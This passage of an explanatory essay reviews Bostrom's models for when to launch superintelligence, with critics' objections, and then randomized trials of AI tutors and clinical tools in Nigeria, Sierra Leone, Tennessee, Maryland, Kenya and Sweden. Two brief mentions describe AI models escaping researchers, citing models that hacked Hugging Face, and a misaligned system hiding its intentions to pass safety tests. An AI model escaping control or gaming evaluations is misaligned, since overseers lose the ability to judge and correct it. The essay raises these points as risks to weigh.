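For example, suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year. Then P* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 per cent, and the risk reaches that level in about eight months. If the risk is 80 per cent and halves every year, r is 0.693 and P* is 3.4 per cent, but the risk reaches that level in 4.6 years.

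| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress favors an early launch because another year of waiting removes little risk while people keep dying. Very fast progress also favors an early launch, because the risk soon becomes so low that there is little left to remove. Waits of several decades occur only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If it starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 31.4 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years here, an error that a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed.)

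The same commenter worried that a government repeating the calculation each year would always get the same wait and so never launch. But in this model, a year of safety progress lowers the risk and shortens the remaining wait by exactly one year. Bostrom does think endless delay could happen in practice, since the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and each new group of leaders may find its own reasons for delay.

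Nobody has measured the risk today or how fast it is falling, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers. His model assumes that people have 40 years of life left on average and a constant chance of dying, which implies that 2.5 per cent of them die each year. The actual figure is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population, or about 62 million people a year at 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so the model overestimates how many would die during a short delay.

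With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, the launch risk in the first example falls from 18.6 to about 6 per cent, and the wait grows from eight months to nearly eleven years. The best wait is somewhat shorter than that, though still years, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged. So even on the person-affecting view, the case for launching almost immediately is weaker than the table suggests.

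### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. If a year of life loses 3 per cent of its value for each year it lies in the future, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth 18. Success then less than doubles the value of a life instead of multiplying it by 35, so waiting becomes more attractive. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

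The optimal wait is shorter if life after a successful launch is better as well as longer. With a 50 per cent risk, 10 per cent progress and the same discount rate, it falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life becomes twice as good and to 4.1 if it becomes ten times as good. It never falls below about 3.6 years, because waiting that long still improves the chance of surviving until a successful launch, which is almost all that matters when life afterwards is extremely good.

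A large improvement in quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner. If life gets no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this risk aversion with a formula from health economics, in which doubling a life makes it only about 67 per cent more valuable. Someone with these preferences would take the bet only if the chance of winning were at least 60 per cent. In the same example, with a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good, risk aversion lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Even this more cautious decision-maker then launches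 with a 20.6 per cent risk of killing everyone.

### A pause after AGI exists

So far safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall", and expects it to shrink as they solve the easier problems. In one of his eight scenarios, AGI arrives in five years. The last column shows what happens to a risk that starts at 50 per cent.

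| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 10% | 29.5% |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 20.6% |
| Following year | 1 year | 25% | 15.4% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 10% | 9.1% |
| After that | No limit | 2% | Falls very slowly |

The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which ends just as progress slows. That pause almost halves the risk, whereas waiting another five years would reduce it by only 6 percentage points. Across the eight scenarios, the best pause for an initial risk of 50 per cent ranges from about four months to four years.

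A government that could also speed up the arrival of AGI would often do so. In the scenario above, it would build AGI immediately and pause for about four years, launching eleven months before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is close to the opposite of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would stop development well before AGI.

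The argument for a late pause depends on the windfall, and Bostrom chose its size without data. He also assumes that all the danger from AGI comes at launch. He recognizes that deployment will probably be gradual, but expects his conclusions to hold in that case too. They might not if AGI can escape while researchers are still studying it, as the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did. Criminals or a hostile government could also steal the system during the pause. If these dangers are large, researchers may lose much of the windfall, and stopping earlier becomes more attractive.

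A late pause also requires someone who is able to carry it out. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause needs no new state powers and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, much shorter than 1.3 years. A longer pause would require cooperation, and he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors. He thinks broader government bans are riskier, partly because they could become permanent. Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during a ban, causing a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends.

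### Launching when the evidence is good enough

If the launch date is fixed in advance, researchers can't use what they learn while they wait to change it. Bostrom therefore models a decision-maker who does not know how dangerous the first AGI is. The chance of catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, all equally likely, so the average is 50 per cent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test.

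The first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk is 40 per cent. Safe systems pass more often, so a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. The decision-maker then chooses whether to launch or keep working. In the scenario where AGI already exists and later progress is slowest, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true risk was 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it was 99 per cent.

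In that scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years with the best fixed launch date to 5.1 years, and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If progress is somewhat faster in the later years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, but by less than 4 per cent, because these tests are rare and crude. They can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

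This version of the model supports rules such as capability thresholds. Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if decision-makers act on the results, so the model doesn't support a company that runs tests and launches on schedule regardless. He also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognize a test and pass it on purpose. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well hide its intentions. If it can, repeated passes may reveal little about the risk, and a decision-maker who trusts them will launch too soon.

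### Lower death rates make waiting cheaper

If fewer people died of ordinary causes, fewer would die during a delay. Suppose medicine doubled the average person's remaining life to 80 years without superintelligence. In the basic model, with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait would grow from 9.4 to 15.3 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to 10 per cent.

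Bostrom tests a much larger change, in which the death rate falls to the 1,400-year level once AGI exists but before anyone launches it. In the scenario where AGI exists today and later progress is slowest, the best pause for a 50 per cent risk grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. People would still launch eventually because they expect life to be better afterward. If near-AGI systems instead doubled the death rate, for instance by helping people make weapons, the best pause for an 80 per cent risk in the same scenario would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

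A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely progress in longevity medicine is, although he admits that it could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that such progress has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

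It is also a reason to steer AI toward medicine. If narrow tools of the kind Aguirre would permit can prevent many deaths, fewer people would die while superintelligence is delayed, so steering and a long pause would support each other. Someone who doubts that these tools can do much without AGI has more reason to want superintelligence soon. The case for haste therefore depends on how much superintelligence would improve on the medicine people could have without it.

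### Who gains from haste

The best launch date for a person depends on how long they expect to live. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years does best to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 does best to wait nearly 13 years. This calculation again assumes the same chance of dying every year. Few young people die in any given year, so their best wait is probably longer still.

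Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a long delay. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, therefore have another reason to favor an earlier launch.

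That reason is weaker if people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from living longer. The young would then risk losing most of a normal life for benefits that hardly count, so the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it probably confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would trade no more than a month.

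Bostrom's claim about the poor also assumes that they would receive the new treatments, which another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubted. If only a tenth of humanity lived 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the go/no-go limit would still be 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any years. An average therefore can't show whether launching sooner helps the poor, and Bostrom's paper doesn't address most questions about who would receive the benefits.

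### Killing 97 per cent to extend the lives of 3 per cent

In footnote 21 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the risk in his rule could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One commenter objected with the example of a government that could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97 per cent today. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as in a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The rule favors this plan, though almost anyone would find it monstrous.

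The commenter then argued that the gamble is even worse than the plan, because the plan leaves survivors who can have children and preserve what people value, while a failed gamble leaves nobody. The commenter concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about future people should prefer the plan, and that if the plan is monstrous, the gamble must be too.

Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include considerations the rule omits. He added that killing people chosen at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the plan would produce extremely unequal outcomes. The commenter answered that the same comparison can be used against the later models, with whatever risk remains at launch. If that risk were 20 per cent, for example, the plan would be to kill one person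 in five for the benefit of the other four.

The objection shows that a higher average life expectancy can't justify a policy by itself, even if the calculation is correct. Whether it also shows that launching is wrong depends on why the plan is monstrous. If it is monstrous because someone deliberately kills, the comparison is weaker, since a developer who launches hopes that nobody will die. But the comparison is strong if the plan is monstrous because it sacrifices people who never agreed to it, since the developer would also endanger people without their consent.

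### Preferences and consent

Häggström's criticism centers on consent, which he points out Bostrom writes nothing about. He argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. His standard would be hard to apply because no institution could hold such a vote. Even if one could, a majority could still impose the danger on everyone else, and some seriously ill people who might choose to take the risk could die before anyone asked them.

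Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents what people want. He suspects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom does measure only how long and how well people live, and people want other things too, such as a future for humanity after their own deaths. Launching superintelligence on their behalf because it raises their life expectancy would be paternalistic.

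Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. A grandmother might want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want to hurry for hers, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström notes that this argument covers only people alive today.

When commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points, Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view and that working out what each part implies is useful. On who decides, he answered that a surgical patient makes the final choice but still benefits from an analysis of the risks.

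Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as a mere result of the calculation. This is partly unfair, since Bostrom states the restriction in his title and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson, and a policymaker could easily remember the slogan and forget the restriction. Häggström's most alarming example, launching at once despite a 95 per cent risk, occurs in the basic model only if safety research makes no progress, so that waiting would gain nothing.

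### Counting future people

Bostrom is better known for arguments that favor the impersonal view. As he recalls in the new paper, his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" showed that even very long delays can be best on that view if they make human extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could last another 100 million years. A ten-year delay would then use up one ten-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one in ten million.

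When the basic model is changed to fit this view, ordinary deaths matter little because new generations replace the people who die. The danger in waiting is the yearly chance, h, that something other than AI destroys civilization first. If superintelligence would remove that danger, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk of launching falls to h/(h + r). The table shows the results for a launch risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

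| Who counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 months | 18.6% |
| People now alive, who give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | About 6% |
| All future people, if h is 1% a year | 8 years | 8.7% |
| All future people, if h is 0.1% a year | 29 years | 0.9% |

The second row comes from a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* who reran Bostrom's basic model. People in this version could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The same sacrifice delayed every launch in Bostrom's first table of waiting times by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. The method is crude because it makes people wait even if safety research is making no progress, but it shows that modest concern for later generations can turn a wait of months into one of a decade.

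The impersonal view can favor a shorter wait if war or engineered pandemics are likely to destroy civilization soon, because superintelligence may then be the safer choice. In these models, neither view supports a permanent ban as long as safety research keeps making progress and other dangers remain, because the risk from superintelligence eventually falls low enough to launch it. A permanent ban would require a different argument, such as that the risk will never fall far enough or that people would not want a world with superintelligence.

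Both views have consequences that many people would reject. One critic in the same discussion argued that the person-affecting view implies that every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. He added that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, politicians would call it a catastrophe, although on a strict person-affecting view little would be lost. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they weighed all possible future people equally. Another commenter objected that the impersonal view makes the interests of everyone now alive almost irrelevant, because there are so many possible future people.

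Most people probably hold a view between the two, in which future generations matter but do not outweigh everyone now alive. The commenter's rerun is closer to that view than either extreme is, and it favors waiting about a decade in the example above.

### Jones's model of growth and risk

Bostrom's models measure the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life, while the economist Charles Jones starts from income. In his 2024 paper on growth and existential risk, which Bostrom summarizes, Jones assumes that AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He asks how long a society that wants to maximize well-being should keep using it.

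Whether the risk of extinction is worth taking depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Richer people gain less well-being from a further rise in income and would lose a better life to extinction, so at some income the risk is no longer worth taking.

In a simplified calculation, the best length of time to use AI depends heavily on how much well-being extra income adds. The calculation assumes that AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that people today value a year of life at six times their yearly spending. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years. Incomes would grow about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 33 per cent. If each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, the best choice is to stop after four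 and a half years, with incomes 57 per cent higher and a total risk of about 4 per cent.

In Jones's model, society should accept a much larger total risk if AI also reduces deaths, because people who are already rich gain little from more income but still value more years of life. Similarly, the highest acceptable risk under Bostrom's go/no-go rule falls from 97 to 33 per cent if superintelligence adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360. If AI mainly makes people richer, even a small risk of extinction can be a good reason to stop early. The case for accepting a large risk depends on AI saving lives that other medicine could not save in time.

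## Field trials of AI in health care and schools

Steering AI toward health and education is worthwhile only if AI improves them, and researchers can test that with existing AI. In a randomized trial, they randomly choose which students, teachers or clinicians get a tool. Apart from the tool, the groups differ only by chance, so a large difference in results is probably due to the tool.

Education researchers usually report an effect size, the difference between the groups' average test scores in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.25 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) averages 14 experiments on AI and learning and finds a gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Results from individual trials vary much more than that, and some have found harm.

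### Nigeria and Sierra Leone

In June and July 2024, the World Bank tested an after-school English program in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students of about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers started each session with a prepared prompt to make the chatbot act as a tutor, then walked around keeping the pairs on task. About half of the eligible students signed up, and participants were chosen from among them by lottery.

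*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lottery winners scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test. Part of that test covered AI and digital skills, which the winners had just been practicing. In English alone, they scored 0.23 SD higher. The most convincing result is that they also scored 0.21 SD higher on the schools' ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered a full year's work.

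But the program also offered 18 hours of supervised English practice that the other students did not get, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra practice. A teacher with a textbook might have produced some of the same gain.

De Simone and colleagues estimate that students learned as much as they normally would in one and a half to two years of school. They put the return at 3.2 years of schooling for every $100, which implies a cost of roughly $50 to $60 per student. They also predict that a full school year of sessions would add 1.2 to 2.2 SD. That prediction extrapolates from a six-week trend, and none of the school trials described here found a learning gain close to that size.

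A later trial in Sierra Leone was a fairer comparison because the AI replaced ordinary lessons instead of adding to them. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks in late 2025, half the classes were assigned to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their mathematics lessons. The feature mostly responds with questions and seldom gives the answer. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and those using Gemini planned their own lessons around it.

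The Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD on a test that an outside firm wrote and scored, though the plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that students there typically gain only 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year, so even a modest effect equals a lot of schooling.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The trial's estimates imply that a student who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. Google's team wants weaker students to gain most, and suspects that poor reading skills and unfamiliarity with computers held some students back. If so, a better model alone would not fix the problem.

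### An AI tutor that students seldom used

The Tennessee trial is the longest of these and the most sobering for people who expect AI tutors to transform schools. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two school years. They randomly assigned grades within each school to use Khan Academy, an online practice program, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Students could also ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Khanmigo, which Khan Academy launched in 2023 after early access to GPT-4, gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers.

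Scores rose by about 0.06 SD per school year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a student who took part throughout the second year. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants readers to focus on this number. It is a reasonable estimate for committed participants, although it comes from the better of the two years.

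The AI may not have caused any of these gains, since other research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo has found similar gains per hour of practice. Nearly every student sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student ignored it on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or requests for jokes. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students used it no more than before. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue is that most students don't use Khanmigo as a tutor.

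However, the program costs only about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and typically adds about 0.3 SD. At $3,000, tutoring one student costs as much as the software for 200. A district with little money could sensibly choose the software even if the chatbot contributes nothing.

Researchers have to compare the same software with and without AI to find out what the AI adds. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison with more than 6,000 students in the same district. The study also varied whether students had to use the tutor after a mistake. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but the benefit on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

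### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

In the fall of 2025, the University of Maryland tested a study assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in courses across almost all of its schools and colleges. Jing Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors to classes with or without the assistant. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, or 4.12 points out of 100 according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian report on the trial. Across all 2,379 students, the drop was 2.88 points, which could be due to chance.

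Only about 15 per cent of students with access ever opened the assistant. If it had harmed only those students, each would have had to lose around 28 points to lower the average by 4.12, which is implausible, so something else must explain most of the drop. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering an official assistant may have signaled that AI was acceptable, leading students to use other chatbots. Students with access also spent less time on course materials and may have gone to fewer office hours. There were only 30 instructors, and they set the grades themselves, so differences in teaching or marking could also explain some of the result.

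The trial is therefore good evidence against giving students a chatbot with little guidance, but weak evidence that using one makes them learn less. The students who did use it mostly asked for answers or explanations, and fewer than 1% of their requests were for feedback on their own work.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses, with about 7,200 students. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD on exams where students couldn't use AI, typically taken with pen and paper in a supervised room. The plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect may be much smaller, but it is very unlikely to be as negative as Maryland's.

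### Why the results differ

| Trial | AI system | Who directed its use | Comparison | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Copilot with GPT-4 | Teachers, using prepared prompts | No after-school program | +0.31 overall, +0.23 in English |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Teachers, in lessons they planned | Ordinary mathematics lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Khanmigo | Mostly the students | Remedial teaching, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
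| Maryland | Assistant with GPT-4o | Mostly the students | Classes without the assistant | −0.37 within the same course |
| 19 universities | Tools for particular courses | Instructors | Classes without the tools | +0.32 |

The larger gains come from trials in which a teacher decided what students would do with the AI. In Sierra Leone, 69 per cent of students in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours Google had requested, because it was part of the lesson. In Tennessee, the practice was compulsory but talking to the tutor was optional. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, found something similar without a chatbot. All 83 Indian schools in their experiment had Khan Academy, and students learned much more in the schools that also got help supervising its use.

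These trials also differ in the students' ages, the subject and the quality of ordinary teaching, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. An earlier experiment in Turkey better isolates the effect of the tool's design. In fall 2023, nearly a thousand high school students practiced mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints, or with no technology. Those with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students working alone, but scored 17 per cent worse on a test taken without it, according to The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024). Many had asked for the answers. Students who used the hint version scored about the same on the test as those who had worked alone, though they thought they had done better.

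Involving teachers does not guarantee a good result either. In spring 2025, a second Turkish trial, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, gave teachers an AI assistant for preparing lessons and exams. Average achievement did not change, but students found their classes less interesting, and those with weaker teachers got lower exam scores (The Hechinger Report, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). Alp Sungu, who led the trial, suspects that weaker teachers used the AI's material unchanged, while stronger ones treated it as a first draft. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial tested this assistant, not AI in general.

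The measured benefit of a tool depends as much on what the comparison group receives as on the tool itself. Almost any organized help looks good compared with no help, which is what the comparison group in Nigeria received. Tennessee's students, however, would have had remedial lessons anyway, and in 14 of the 18 schools the comparison classes used other practice software. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 SD when British students used an AI tutor for science revision instead of revising as usual. However, 31 per cent of the students never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

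A few trials set AI against good human teaching:

- In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 students in five British schools. Expert human tutors checked every message before sending it. Students then solved later problems 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent after help from human tutors alone and 56 per cent after fixed hints, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*.
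- At Harvard, 194 physics students took one lesson with a specially built AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The median test score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, and the AI lesson took less time. But the students took the test immediately, so it could not measure how much they would remember.
- *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. It counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 SD, a margin about as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

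Together, these results are good evidence that AI can teach about as well as a person when a student is already working with it. They don't show how to get students to work with it, which was the problem in Tennessee's schools.

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

A tool can improve a clinician's decisions without making patients healthier. The trials at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, are the clearest example. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda's system, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes.

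Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda, OpenAI and the local government, compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Physicians judged what counted as an error, so these figures measure the quality of care rather than patient outcomes.

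In a 2025 randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues divided 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics into two groups and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group.

Those raw rates are slightly better without AI, but the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range is from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial did not show a benefit but cannot rule out a modest one.

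Modest benefits are hard to detect when few patients do badly. If AI Consult prevented one treatment failure in ten, a group of this size would have about 85 failures instead of 94, and chance often produces a difference that small. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital stays.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan more often in the AI group's notes, which partly supports the earlier finding of fewer errors. But the experts were rating what clinicians had written, and an assistant that prompts clinicians to write more can improve their notes more than their care. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or started treatment for high blood pressure.

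One reason may be that clinicians often disregarded the advice. The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified 72 per cent of the time. A more accurate model would change little if clinicians responded to it the same way.

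The trial may also have missed some benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A child with such a defect might seem fine two weeks later, in which case the trial would not have counted a missed diagnosis as a failure. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

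Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system, but a tool this cheap to run would be worth using even if it prevented very few treatment failures.

### More cancers found in Sweden

The largest of these trials, conducted in Sweden, tested a different kind of AI, a specialized program that reads breast X-rays. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial assigned 105,915 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, the program determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot possible cancers.

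Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers without raising more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. A second expert had checked every scan in the standard group, so the comparison was with good care. The saved time alone would be valuable to a health service short of radiologists.

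Finding more cancers does not always help women, because some would never have made them ill. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening has often missed these cancers, and they tend to be more dangerous. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12 per cent fewer, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial's main conclusion is that AI-supported screening is no worse than standard screening on this measure.

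According to epocrates, screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, counting interval cancers as missed. Together with the interval rates, these figures imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, but treating others may do more harm than good. Researchers would have to compare deaths over many years to learn which effect is larger.

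### From trials to national programs and future models

A good trial can show what one tool did for the people who used it in one setting, but not what a ministry would get by buying it for a whole country. The Nigerian program chose schools with computer labs and students who volunteered, and it sent trained monitors to check on sessions. A national program would have to reach schools with unreliable electricity and teachers who hadn't asked for it. Penda's clinics are urban and private, and they already use electronic records. National adoption also depends on budgets and institutions that none of these trials tested.

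The models in these trials are also weaker than the best ones available in December 2026. When the Turkish students practiced in 2023, ChatGPT answered their mathematics problems correctly only half of the time. GPT-4o, the model in both the Kenyan and Maryland trials, dates from 2024. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" that newer models may surpass. Gemini changed from version 2.5 to 3.0 during the Sierra Leone trial, but students took no test at the changeover to show whether the newer model taught better. *StudentBench* is better suited to comparing models because it assigns students to different ones at random and adds new models as companies release them.

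The benefit to weigh against a halt is what a better model would add, because a halt to training would not by itself take away any of the tools in these trials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, and most proposed halts would not cover narrow tools like the Swedish program. Governments could train teachers, persuade clinicians to act on good advice and run larger trials while frontier model development was paused. In Tennessee and Kenya, that work would probably have done more good than a more capable model, at least in the short run.

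A better model might overcome some of these obstacles. Oreopoulos and Low think students might engage more with a tutor that could speak, see their work, remember them and offer help before they asked. A system reliable enough to treat simple illnesses by itself could serve places without a clinician. These possibilities give supporters of continued development a reasonable argument, but they are predictions.

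The trials provide even less evidence about whether AI could help develop new medicines. They tested AI as an assistant to teachers, clinicians and radiologists, while Bostrom's case for haste depends on treatments that nobody has invented. An AI tutor's success or failure is poor evidence of whether a future model could help cure malaria.

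## How soon AI's benefits arrive and who gets them

The field trials took place at sites that already had the devices, electricity and staff they needed. Much of the world lacks at least one of these, so a tool that works in a trial may take years to reach the people who would gain most from it. New medicines usually take longer. These delays help determine who would lose out from a pause in AI development, and how much.

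### The World Bank's case for optimism

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, is an optimistic assessment of what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. It argues that a country with too few doctors, agricultural advisers and skilled officials may need generations to train enough of them, while AI can supply some of their knowledge much sooner. For example, a nurse with software that interprets scans can do part of a specialist's job.

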